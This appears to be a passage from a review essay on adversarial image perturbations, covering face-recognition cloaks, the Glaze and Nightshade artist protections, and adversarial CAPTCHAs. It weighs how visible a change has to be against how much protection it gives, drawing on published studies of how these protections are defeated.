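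An investigator may still look through a list of possible matches at the end of the process. If the owner's cloaked photograph is on the list, the investigator will recognise the face despite the cloak. A visible cloak that left the face recognisable would have the same weakness, so the investigator's review gives the owner no reason to prefer an invisible one.

That leaves two ways to read the demand for imperceptible cloaks. It could be a condition of use, since a tool that spoils photographs will not protect people who refuse to post the results. Or it could be a preference for good pictures, and people might accept lower quality in exchange for privacy. On either reading, the limit can bind in the sense used earlier, because a larger change might protect the owner better. The readings differ on whether owners stop using the tool once the change reaches a certain size, and whether that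 is the size at which it first becomes visible.

### How much change, and how much protection

LowKey provides the clearest evidence of what a larger change achieves. Cherepanova and colleagues altered full-size photographs of ten people, running the algorithm for more steps to make the change stronger. They counted how often two commercial services recognised new photographs of the same people.

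| Strength of the change | Amazon: among the 50 closest matches | Microsoft: top match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 steps | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 steps | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| 30 steps | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 40 steps | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 steps | 32.5% | 0.0% |

The faintest change gave little protection. Against Amazon, most of the benefit came between 10 and 30 steps, and further steps added almost nothing, whereas against Microsoft the last 20 steps removed most of the remaining matches. Reducing the change on ordinary-sized pictures also weakened the protection. When the team raised α, the penalty on visible change, from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rate for the top 50 rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

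Fawkes shows the same trade-off in a test against a model that the team had made unusually resistant to perturbations. Cloaks gave only 64% protection, but this rose to 100% once the DSSIM distance exceeded 0.01. Shan and colleagues suggest that a very privacy-conscious person could choose the more visible version, so they treat visibility as a matter of preference.

How much visible change owners would accept is much less certain. Shan and colleagues report no test with viewers, and neither they nor Cherepanova and colleagues asked people which cloaked photographs they would be willing to post. The two teams also disagree about how visible a cloak is. Shan and colleagues call a change at their full budget barely detectable. Cherepanova and colleagues used Shan and colleagues' tool at its strongest setting and found that it drew moustaches or lines on the nose. They also mention a *New York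 Times* journalist who thought the samples she saw were heavily distorted. They admit that their own tool, LowKey, is noticeable too, since it changes skin texture and adds spots. They suspect that it may be impossible to fool the best recognisers without a visible change.

Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, despite those distortions. That shows interest in the idea, but people may have tried it once, disliked the moustache and posted the original. Many people happily post photographs with filters that smooth the skin or change the colours, so they accept some visible changes, though they might reject unflattering ones.

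Appearance also matters more here than in most cases because a cloak protects the owner only if nearly all of the owner's photographs have one. In the Fawkes experiments, protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of the photographs were uncloaked, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph could be enough to undo it. If an owner likes 95% of the cloaked versions and judges each one separately, the chance of liking all 20 in a set of 20 is only about 36%. An owner who posts the original of even one favourite picture may lose most of the protection on the others. The owner's taste sets the limit on visible change, but exceeding that limit occasionally can do as much damage as breaking a strict rule. The owner can avoid this by not posting pictures that look bad when cloaked.

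### Alternatives that people can see

Shan and colleagues dismiss conspicuous hats, glasses and sweaters as impractical for normal use, along with editing tools that dramatically alter the face. Such edits do protect the person, but a wedding photo is little use if friends can't recognise the bride. Preserving the content is therefore close to a hard constraint, while hiding the change is not. *FoggySight* (2020), which describes another cloaking scheme, similarly recommends hiding the face from people as well as machines when someone needs stronger privacy, and presents its own method for people who still want some use from their photographs.

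Make-up falls between the two. Several programs add it digitally, choosing colours and shapes that mislead a recogniser. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs protect well but often produce highly visible make-up, which people who don't normally wear it may not want. Someone who does might accept a striking lipstick. This is good evidence for the picture-quality reading, because whether the change is acceptable depends on the owner's taste and not on deceiving any person who sees the picture.

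Posting fewer photographs also helps, without altering the rest. When Cherepanova and colleagues put only five photographs of each protected person in the database, instead of about 17, Amazon's rate for the top 50 fell from 32.5% to 11%. Posting none gives the firm nothing from the owner's own account, however much face recognition improves, but it also defeats the purpose of having the account. An owner who prefers a cloak to staying offline wants to share pictures, so preserving their quality is a large part of what the tool has to do.

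### The protector moves first

A phisher whose page stops working can put up a new one, and an ad network can compute a new pattern, but the owner of a photograph loses control of it as soon as somebody copies it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues base their criticism on this difference. They describe a game played in rounds, in which the owner posts altered photographs and the firm then decides how to train its model on everything it has collected. The firm needs only one method that works on the old photographs. It can then ignore newer photographs, because faces change slowly and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. To stay protected, the owner needs a cloak that defeats every model the firm may use in the years after the photographs are posted.

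The team tested two ways the firm could defeat the cloaks, using more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each experiment, the team cloaked all of one celebrity's pictures in the firm's collection, then averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Without any countermeasure, an older model misidentified the protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for everyone else.

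A firm that knows about the tools can adapt its model to them. Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, so the team cloaked photographs of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise the cloaked and original versions as the same person. The training also worked for people whose cloaked photographs the model had not seen. All the cloaks failed, and the error rate was no higher for protected people than for anyone else.

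A firm that has never heard of the cloaking tools can still defeat them by waiting for newer face recognition models. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, caused substantial errors only in the model it directly targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, defeated several established models but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but largely failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the team had adapted to faces. That model made errors on about 8% of ordinary photographs and 16% of those cloaked with LowKey.

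Updating the tool didn't protect its early users. When half of a person's photographs had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the model's error rate was 6%. The same model failed every time when all the photographs had the new cloak. The firm didn't have to give up accuracy either. The team combined two models, using the more resistant one only when the more accurate one had low confidence, and matched MagFace's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

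The experiments may have favoured the firm in some ways, because the photographs came from curated collections and only one person at a time used a cloak. They also favoured the owner, because only the top match counted, all of that person's photographs were cloaked, and the photographs were already aligned and cropped, so the cloaks didn't have to survive a real system's unknown processing. The argument about who moves first doesn't depend on these details. It also applies to people who had photographs online before cloaking tools existed, because a firm can match new pictures using only the older, uncloaked ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition. They worry that the tools may do harm by persuading cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

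The tool-makers had already conceded much of this. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a future workaround might expose photographs that people had already protected, and called Fawkes a first step. Cherepanova and colleagues warned that specially built systems might get around LowKey, and told users to remain careful. Shan and colleagues also expected cloaks to improve alongside recognisers, but better cloaks cannot protect pictures already in a firm's collection. Four of the Fawkes team later surveyed the field in *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) and discussed the long-term technical and social challenges that such tools face.

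A defender of cloaks could still say that temporary protection is worth having. If someone was going to post the photographs anyway, a cloak that works for a year only reduces picture quality somewhat and may spare them a year of easy identification. But someone who posts photographs only because a cloak is available is worse off than if they had posted nothing.

### Would a more visible cloak have lasted?

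A larger change would probably have helped for a while. The Fawkes test in which protection rose from 64% to 100% suggests that a more visible cloak can work against a more resistant model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test cloaks larger than the tools offered, so we can't tell from their results how much longer a larger cloak might have lasted.

They did use both tools at their strongest settings, though, and Cherepanova and colleagues could see the damage at those settings, so the cloaks that failed were visible ones. If a tool adds heavier distortion, a firm that adapts will train on that too, and the owner still can't change the old photographs.

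However large the change, a picture in which friends can recognise the person still contains enough information to identify the face, and a better model may learn to use it. Blurring or replacing the face avoids this to the extent that it removes the information, but the picture is then no longer useful as a picture of the owner. Requiring the change to be invisible makes cloaking harder, but it would be hard anyway because of when the owner has to act and what the picture has to preserve.

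People who change their appearance in front of the camera can change it again when recognisers improve. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes patterns that people paint on their faces to prevent recognition, which the researchers tested with 20 people and 1,120 photographs. The patterns are easy to see, but the wearer can replace them at any time. A firm that keeps the footage can run a better model on it later, so the advantage is greatest where the system has to identify people on the spot.

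### Newer cloaks and current recognisers

Recent tools are more convenient. FaceCloak, by Yahn and colleagues, needs one photograph of a person. It generates a few synthetic pictures of the same face with different expressions and lighting, then computes a single mask that the person can add to any later photograph. On average across six recognisers, the mask prevented a correct top match 85% to 88% of the time, depending on the model used to compute it. The best competing method in each comparison did so 77% to 82% of the time.

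FaceCloak also allows larger changes in finely textured areas, where noise is harder to see than on a smooth cheek, and around the eyes, nose and mouth, which matter most for recognition. The changes around these facial features may be easier to notice, though. In the study by Sen and colleagues, people noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than changes scattered over the picture, and people looking at their own photos are likely to examine the eyes even more closely.

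The high protection rates reported for face cloaks may not hold against real systems. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how 13 face-privacy methods published since 2021 had been tested. Most tests gave the recogniser either the whole photograph, shrunk to size, or a simple box around the face. Deployed systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and crop it. This resamples the picture, which can weaken or destroy a finely tuned perturbation.

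The team ran the same altered files through both procedures. A standard attack that changed each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255 succeeded 54.8% of the time on whole photographs and 24.4% after realistic alignment. On three newer recognisers, its success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. An attack with a 72% success rate in the usual test worked 13% of the time against the commercial service Face++ and 8% against Amazon's.

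A larger budget made up for much of this on the four older recognisers. In a separate run with realistic alignment, success rose from about 0.5% at 8 steps to 37% at 16 and 91% at 32. The panda's perturbation was about one step, so these are large changes by the standards of that research. Limiting the change clearly reduces the owner's protection, but the owner can also gain protection without a worse picture. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment in the calculation, as LowKey had done in 2021, the 16-step attack's success on the three newer recognisers rose from 1.9% to 47.3%. They checked image quality and found that the gain did not come from extra distortion.

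They did not re-test Fawkes or LowKey, so the evidence on those two tools still comes mainly from 2021, when Fawkes was already failing against the newest face recogniser and LowKey against an adapted version of CLIP.

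## Glaze and Nightshade: how much change will artists accept?

Illustrators who post paintings online have much the same problem as people who post wedding photographs, but the paintings also advertise a business. Anyone can download about 20 of them and use them to fine-tune an image generator, giving an existing model extra training so that it learns the artist's style. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did it with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared the model publicly.

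Several members of the Fawkes team responded with Glaze, a free program that adds a cloak to a painting before the artist posts it. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) also asked more than a thousand artists which cloaked pictures they would post, a question the studies of face cloaks had not answered.

### How Glaze misleads a model about style

Cloaks designed for faces work poorly on paintings. A face recogniser's features mostly describe who somebody is, but an image generator has to rebuild a whole picture from its features, so they also record objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of them wastes much of its budget on things unrelated to style. Glaze avoids this in three steps:

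1. *Choose a target style.* The program measures how far the artist's average features lie from those of many other styles. It picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance.
2. *Repaint the picture.* A style-transfer model, Ω, produces a version of the painting x in the target style T, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh, with the same subject and layout.
3. *Compute the cloak.* The program looks for the cloak δ that solves: minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) subject to |δ| < p. Here Φ is the feature extractor, |δ| is the LPIPS distance from the original, and p is the budget.

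The original and the repainted version show the same scene, so their features differ mainly in style, and the cloak's limited changes go mainly toward shifting style. The artist posts only the cloaked image, x + δ. A model fine-tuned on such images associates the artist's name with a style closer to the target. When Shan, Cryan and colleagues adapted Fawkes to paintings and gave it the same perturbation limit, artists rated its protection successful 41% of the time, compared with about 93% for Glaze.

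Partial protection is also more useful for art than for faces. A face recogniser returns a single name, so a weak cloak may not change the result, but even a small shift in style changes what an image generator draws. In the team's tests, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of the artist's work was cloaked.

### What 1,156 artists would post

The survey reached artists through professional groups such as the Concept Art Association. Each of the 1,156 artists saw three randomly chosen pairs of pictures, with an original beside its cloaked version, and said whether they were willing to post the cloaked one on their own website instead.

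To measure protection, the team fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on cloaked work and showed artists four of the resulting imitations next to four originals. The table gives the share of ratings of the protection that were "successful" or "very successful", and the share of imitations that an image classifier no longer placed in the artist's genre.

| Budget p | Artists willing to post | Protection rated successful | Imitations in a different genre |
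|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cloak) | – | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | between 33% and 92% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The artists had both versions in front of them, so the second column measures how much change they would tolerate and is only weak evidence of whether they could see it. At 0.2 the cloak is easy to see, but a third of them would still have posted the picture. Some said that losing their style would be a disaster and that they would give up some image quality to prevent it. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or reduced the resolution of what they posted, both of which damage a picture more obviously than a faint cloak.

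Invisibility is therefore not a strict requirement for artists, but according to these figures, relaxing it adds little protection. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased protection by less than three percentage points and reduced the number of artists willing to use the tool by nearly two-thirds. If willingness and protection are independent, a fixed budget of 0.05 would protect about 86% of artists (0.92 × 0.933) and a fixed budget of 0.2 about 32%. The larger budget would protect more artists only if protection at 0.05 fell below about 34%. Shan, Cryan and colleagues chose 0.05 for their experiments, although the released program lets each user pick a stronger setting.

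The survey has some weaknesses. The respondents came from groups that were already campaigning against AI imitation, which probably made them more tolerant than other artists. Since the team chose the pairs at random, hardly anyone was judging their own work, and artists may be less tolerant of changes to a painting they spent a month on. Some may also have said they would post a picture that they wouldn't actually post. In slides for a talk about the tool, the Glaze Project listed "less artifacts" among its planned improvements, so the team still considered visible traces a drawback after the release.

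### Clients and forgers

Nobody asked the same question of the people who pay for art. Clients browsing a portfolio usually haven't seen the original, so the cloak only has to look like part of the picture. But they are judging the artist's skill, and a muddy sky could lose the artist a commission whether or not they know the cause. The artist can limit the damage by explaining the cloak and sending the buyer an uncloaked file after the sale.

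Suppose that a more visible cloak costs an artist a fraction d of their income, that successful imitation would cost a fraction m, and that the more visible cloak prevents imitation in an additional fraction g of cases. The artist should accept it when

d < m × g.

In the team's figures, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 gives a g of 0.028. So even if imitation would wipe out the artist's income, the more visible cloak is worthwhile only if it puts off fewer than about 3% of customers. If a forger could defeat small cloaks but not large ones, g would be much bigger, and more damage would be worth accepting.

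A forger imitating an artist's style handles perhaps 20 pictures and can inspect each one, though a very faint cloak might escape notice. But a forger who asks for one artist's style and gets something like Van Gogh's will soon guess the reason, however faint the cloak was. Artists haven't tried to hide their use of Glaze either. Karla Ortiz, who advised the Glaze team, painted *Musa Victoriosa* to be the first work publicly released with Glaze's protection. The protection therefore depends on whether a forger who knows about the cloak can remove it.

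### Cleaning the pictures first

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected versions. They then tried four ways of weakening the protection, mostly with software that already existed when the tools came out. The best single method adds random noise to each picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and removes noise.

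People recruited online compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the same art without protection. The table shows how often they thought the picture from the model trained on protected art matched the artist's style better. If the protection made no difference, they would choose that picture half the time. Each figure is based on 500 judgements.

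| Tool | No cleaning | Noise and upscaling | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 30.8% | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| Mist | 19.4% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8% | 44.0% | 52.4% |

Noise and upscaling removed most but not all of the protection. The last column slightly overstates the forger's success, because it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt on unprotected art. A real forger can also make several attempts and keep the best, though. Hönig and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked which picture had the higher quality, with the figures for Glaze rising from 22.2% to 39.4% and then 56.6%.

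Even without cleaning, Glaze did much worse than its makers had reported. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original study implied a figure of at most 10%. They attributed the gap mainly to small differences in how the two teams fine-tuned the model. The Glaze team's program used an older version of Stable Diffusion than their paper stated, and it produced poorer imitations even from unprotected art. An artist can't control which program a forger uses, so a protection that depends on this choice is fragile.

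In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team objected that IMPRESS, an earlier cleaning method, had been evaluated with automatic measures and worked badly on artists the generator did not already know. Hönig and colleagues used human judgements instead. With noise and upscaling, they got almost the same result for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

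A stronger objection to their study is that the judges were not artists, who might notice flaws other people miss. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study exposing the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that ordinary people's opinions matter because they may buy the imitations. That argument is reasonable if the harm is lost sales, but less so if an artist fears losing work from art directors with trained eyes.

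The averages also combine very different results for individual artists. Judges preferred the style of the cleaned imitation 30% of the time for one contemporary artist protected by Glaze, and 58% of the time for another. Artists have no way to find out from the tools which figure is closer to their own case.

### Would a larger change have held?

Hönig and colleagues had already set the tools to protect as strongly as possible, running Glaze at its highest intensity and letting the other two change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. So the failures did not come from choosing the faintest settings, though larger changes to the images might still have protected them better.

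Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, which came out after the main study, altered pictures more visibly than the earlier versions. Hönig and colleagues tried them on the work of one contemporary artist with a cartoon-like style, who had given permission. After they added noise to the pictures and upscaled them, the visible marks were gone and the imitations were almost perfect. This is much weaker evidence than the main study, because they inspected only one artist's work by eye and did not collect the 500 judgements. But it suggests that artists' tolerance for visible changes was not what limited the tools' protection.

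This is plausible because an upscaler redraws fine detail according to what pictures usually look like, and so replaces anything that resembles noise, visible or not. To survive, a cloak would probably have to alter the shapes, colours or brushwork that the upscaler keeps, and these are what the client wants to see. A large enough cloak must work, because a picture completely covered by a pattern has no style left to copy. But nobody seems to have tested a budget of 0.2 against noise and upscaling, so the evidence doesn't show how much smaller a cloak could be and still work.

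Together, the two studies suggest that the limit on visibility makes little difference to how well artists are protected. A faint cloak gives nearly as much protection as a more visible one against a forger who takes no precautions, at least by the Glaze team's measure. When the pictures were cleaned first, the more visible versions did not help. The limit would matter only if some larger changes survived cleaning and were still acceptable to artists, and nobody has yet found any.

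The Glaze Project responded with version 2.1, which made what the project called "short term tweaks" to version 2.0 to better resist noise and upscaling. The project thinks Hönig and colleagues underestimate artists, who understand that the contest is ongoing and will cloak their pictures again as the tools improve. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 targets their methods, but reply that it does nothing for pictures that forgers have already downloaded. The same disadvantage of having to move first undermined face cloaks.

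Artists may suffer less from this disadvantage than people protecting their faces, because a style can change much faster than a face. In the 2023 survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of these worried less about theft of their older styles. Over 40% of those with work online expected to add at least a quarter to it within a year. A better cloak could therefore protect the work that brings in their next commissions. It offers less to an established artist whose mature style is already widely available online.

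### Nightshade attacks the meaning of a word

Glaze is meant to stop a forger who fine-tunes a model on one artist's pictures. It does little against companies that train the generator itself on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, so the same laboratory built Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Nightshade is meant to corrupt what a model draws for a common word, whoever is using the model.

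Suppose the word is "dog" and the attacker wants the model to draw cats instead. Nightshade takes real pictures of dogs with captions that clearly concern dogs. It also has a generator produce typical pictures of cats. It then perturbs each dog picture, x, until its features resemble those of a cat picture, xₐ:

minimise Dist(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)) subject to |δ| < p,

where F is the generator's feature extractor and |δ| is again an LPIPS distance, with p set at 0.07. People still see a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model receives something close to a cat labelled "dog".

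Even when a model trains on billions of pictures, only a small share may show any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appeared in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns counted appeared in under 0.04%. Natural pictures of dogs also vary a great deal, while Nightshade's all push the model in the same direction. When Shan, Ding and colleagues trained existing generators on 100,000 new pictures, including 200 poisoned ones, the attack on a word succeeded more than 84% of the time. It also affected related words such as "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning 250 different words with 100 pictures each sharply reduced the quality of everything the generator drew.

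Poisoning a large model from the start would take many more pictures. For a generator that the team trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the word. If the same ratio held for all 600 million pictures, "dog" alone would require around 12,000. Artists could reach that number only by working together, so each one who refuses the cloak because of how it looks weakens the attack for everyone. The team didn't ask artists about pictures cloaked by Nightshade, and the 185 people in its user study judged only the images generated by the poisoned models. Nightshade's budget of 0.07 falls between two levels in the Glaze survey, one that 92% of artists would accept and one that 33% would, though the two tools' cloaks may not look equally bad at the same level.

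### When a data curator notices

Shan, Ding and colleagues wanted the poisoned pictures to escape both human and automated inspection. Companies that collect training data could discard anything suspicious, which seems like a strong reason to keep the change invisible.

The team first tried a cruder attack that gave ordinary cat pictures captions about dogs. It worked with about 1,000 pictures, but software that checks whether a caption fits its picture caught 89% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures. At the same false-alarm rate, the software caught only 47% of Nightshade's pictures. To get past such a check, a picture has to keep matching its caption, but the change to it can be visible, because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

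Human curators, who would notice visible noise, see almost none of these pictures. Someone looking at one picture a second, day and night, would need 19 years to get through 600 million. According to Shan, Ding and colleagues, data collectors typically remove only pictures whose captions are too short or don't match. A company could add a filter for noisy or ugly pictures, which would put conspicuous cloaks at a disadvantage. The team tested several other automatic filters but not this one.

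Artists may even be content for a company to detect their poisoned pictures and leave them out of its training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues point out that Nightshade has then worked as a "do-not-train" filter. Many artists in the Glaze survey objected above all to companies taking their work without permission or payment. Discarding a picture meets that objection, although the picture then can't damage the model.

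Most poisoners have more to fear from discovery than artists do. *Pick your Poison* (2023) explains that if an attack is easy to detect, the developer may examine the model more closely, reject it or train it again. That ruins a plan to keep a hidden weakness in the model. But artists who want to make unlicensed training expensive partly succeed when a company has to repeat its training. They also want companies to know that poisoned pictures are out there, because poisoning can only deter companies that know about it.

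A company defeats both aims if it finds the pictures, removes the cloaks and trains on them anyway. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed how to do this in *LightShed*. Anyone can run Nightshade, so they used it to make poisoned examples and trained a program to recognise the patterns it leaves. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the same program, explains that the program suppresses the subject of a picture and amplifies any regular perturbation. The program then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the picture.

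LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures in the test and raised no false alarms. It did far better than the filters Shan, Ding and colleagues had tried, one of which left an average of 159 poisoned pictures out of 300, still enough for the attack to work. At its test rate, LightShed would usually catch every poisoned picture in a batch of 300.

These figures come from tests on a tool that LightShed had been trained on, and a new version of Nightshade might evade the detector until somebody retrained it. However, Foerster and colleagues report that a single detector can recognise images altered by several tools, including Glaze. Making a cloak less visible to people doesn't protect against such a detector, as was also true with Fawkes. A more visible cloak might be harder to remove cleanly, but it would probably be at least as easy to detect.

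### Watermarks, small files and staying offline

The artists who already used watermarks or low resolution had accepted visible damage to protect their work. These measures were meant for an older kind of theft, since a small file prints poorly and a watermark across the middle makes a stolen picture harder to sell.

Neither a smaller file nor a watermark is an obvious obstacle to copying a style. Hönig and colleagues cropped every picture to 512 by 512 pixels before training, so a forger gains little from a larger file. A watermark that covered much of the picture might harm the imitation more, since the model could learn to draw it too, but neither Hönig's team nor the Glaze team tested this. Watermarks can at least identify the artist. Clients may also mind a deliberate mark less than a strange texture that looks like bad painting.

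Artists can also ask companies not to use their work, through opt-out lists or website instructions to crawlers. Compliance is voluntary, and Shan, Ding and colleagues proposed Nightshade partly to give companies a reason to comply. Someone who has decided to copy an artist's style is even less likely to honour such a request.

Artists can reliably protect their work only by not posting it. More than 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey posted their art online, and about half of these had cut back or expected to. Of those, 55% thought it would significantly harm their careers. Cloaks appeal to artists because withholding work is so damaging. Hönig and colleagues therefore share a worry raised about face cloaks, that an ineffective tool could be worse than none.

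### The tools in 2026

Artists have kept downloading the tools despite doubts about their effectiveness. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. By 2025 the combined total had passed 8.8 million, according to LightShed's project page. As with Fawkes, download counts don't show how many cloaked pictures are online or which settings artists choose.

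A July 2026 copy of the Glaze Project's website listed two known attacks on Glaze, IMPRESS and the use of noise and upscaling, but not LightShed. The site described version 2.1 as more resistant to noise and upscaling. LightShed's developers present it as a warning and have restricted its code to researchers. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster said artists "are still at risk" and called for better tools.

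Forgers may not need specialised code. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models can now defeat protective perturbations, and predicts that the threat will grow as those models improve. The paper's definition of a perturbation includes visible changes as well as imperceptible ones.

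## CAPTCHAs: solvers with no one to fool, designers with users to keep

Unlike an artist's cloaked painting, the picture in a CAPTCHA doesn't need to look good. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, for example by asking visitors to type distorted letters or click every photograph of a bus. It is meant to stop programs from opening accounts or trying stolen passwords in bulk. As programs got better at these tests, researchers proposed adding adversarial noise to the pictures so that programs would misread them but people would not.

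Either the designer or the solver might be called the attacker. In work on adversarial examples, the attacker is whoever tries to make a model err, which here is the designer who adds the noise. People who run websites use the word for whoever sends the solving program. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) avoids the confusion by calling the designer's work an "adversarial attack" and the solver's a "CAPTCHA crack".

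Imperceptibility doesn't help the solver, because another program checks the clicks or typed letters it submits and no person is watching. The solver may still have to pass for human in other ways. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) found that Google's widely used reCAPTCHAv2 relies heavily on cookies and browsing history when it evaluates a visitor, but that check is also automatic and doesn't depend on what a person can see. The designer, however, has a human observer for every picture, because visitors have to study it to answer.

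### Noise that survives cleaning

Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, describe a scheme that shows the visitor one noisy photograph and a set of ordinary pictures of different things. The visitor clicks the picture of the same kind of object as in the noisy photograph. The team wanted programs to pass no more than 1.5% of the time.

The method behind the panda fooled the team's network on 97.8% of photographs, but its noise was too easy to remove. A solver can clean a picture before classifying it, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, restored the correct label for 61% of the altered photographs. Handwritten digits were even easier to clean. The originals contain only black and white, so changing every grey pixel to the nearer of the two undid the attack 97.6% of the time. An older way of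 computing the noise resisted the median filter better, but the filter still restored the correct label for 16% of the photographs, and each altered photograph took about two minutes to make.

Osadchy and colleagues therefore made the filter part of the calculation:

1. *Choose the classes.* The program takes a new photograph, I, that the network recognises, and picks a wrong class, C_d, at random.
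2. *Push the picture towards the wrong class.* It repeats I ← I − ε·sign(∇ᵢJ(W, I, C_d)), where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the picture, W the network's parameters and J its cost function, until the network chooses C_d with at least 80% confidence. The minus sign lowers the error for the wrong label, whereas the panda's pattern raised the error for the right one.
3. *Try to clean it.* It applies a median filter. If the network now recognises the original object, the program increases ε and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

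This takes about a second per picture. In the paper's example, the network labels the original photograph a Shetland sheepdog, the noisy version a tandem bicycle with 98% confidence, and the filtered version a chain-link fence. The service discards the original afterwards, so the solver has no clean copy to compare with the noisy one.

### A budget set by legibility

Osadchy and colleagues require the noise to be "perceptually small", by which they mean small enough that people can still recognize the picture. They were drawn to adversarial noise partly because it can be almost imperceptible, but they accept that theirs is more noticeable than earlier kinds. None of the three steps measures how visible it is. The program keeps adding noise until the filter fails, and the team checked afterwards whether people could still answer. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to survive cleaning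 but weak enough to leave the picture recognizable.

*Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (2019) also calls for as little visible noise as possible in CAPTCHAs, because noise makes pictures harder for legitimate users to classify, especially when time is limited. The noise doesn't need to be secret. Visitors already know they are taking a test, and a website could announce the noise without helping a solver much. Osadchy and colleagues assume that the solver knows the whole procedure, including the network and its settings.

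The noise is a content-preserving perturbation, since it is acceptable however obvious it is, as long as people can still name the object. The designer has more freedom than that category suggests, because they do not have to use a particular photograph. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, generate adversarial pictures from a description, without an original picture. They argue that perturbing an existing picture can distort it enough to hinder people. Their pictures are closer to content-constrained inputs, which only have to show the required content.

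### What the tests with people found

Osadchy and colleagues recruited 472 people online and gave each of them ten challenges, with 8, 12, 16 or 20 pictures to choose from. The table shows how they did on a single challenge. The last two columns give the chance of passing two in a row, for a person and for a program that guesses, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Pictures to choose from | Correct answers | Average time | Person passes two | Guessing program passes two |
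|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.2% | 6.0 s | 79.5% | 1.56% |
| 12 | 86.7% | 7.7 s | 75.1% | 0.69% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 8.4 s | 64.0% | 0.39% |
| 20 | 74.4% | 9.7 s | 55.3% | 0.25% |

The team recommended two challenges with 12 pictures each, because 8 pictures narrowly missed the 1.5% limit. Going from 8 to 12 pictures stops another 0.87% of guessing programs but turns away another 4.4% of people. For a site that gets equal numbers of both, the change is worthwhile only if stopping one more program justifies turning away about five people.

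The recommended version barely meets the team's own usability standard, a pass rate above 75% within an average of 15 seconds. Two challenges take 15.3 seconds on average. Participants said they were satisfied overall, but rated the test less friendly and more difficult as the number of pictures grew. Users' errors, time and annoyance limit how hard the designer can make the test for programs.

The study doesn't show how much of this burden comes from the noise. The team reports no results for clean photographs, and people may have made mistakes because some objects were ambiguous. The team also discarded 182 of the 4,720 answers, mostly from people who seemed to have been interrupted or to be clicking at random. Even if all those answers were wrong, the overall success rate would fall only from 83% to 79%.

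### What the tests with programs found

The noise worked well against the programs of its time. Seven kinds of filter restored the correct label for at most 0.3% of 1,000 noisy pictures. Three other networks, which recognised 56% to 61% of the clean photographs, recognised no more than 0.1% of the noisy ones. The team also retrained its own network on noisy pictures five times, but freshly computed noise fooled it each time.

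These figures overstate the protection because they count only the network's first choice among 1,000 labels. A solver has to choose among 12 pictures, and the designer leaves the deceiving class out of them, so the solver can ignore the network's first choice and pick whichever of the 12 the network ranks highest. If that pick were right 30% of the time, the solver would pass two challenges 9% of the time, six times the limit.

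Retries help the solver too. A program that guesses passes the recommended test once in 144 attempts on average. If a site allows it 20 attempts, it has about a 13% chance of passing at least once.

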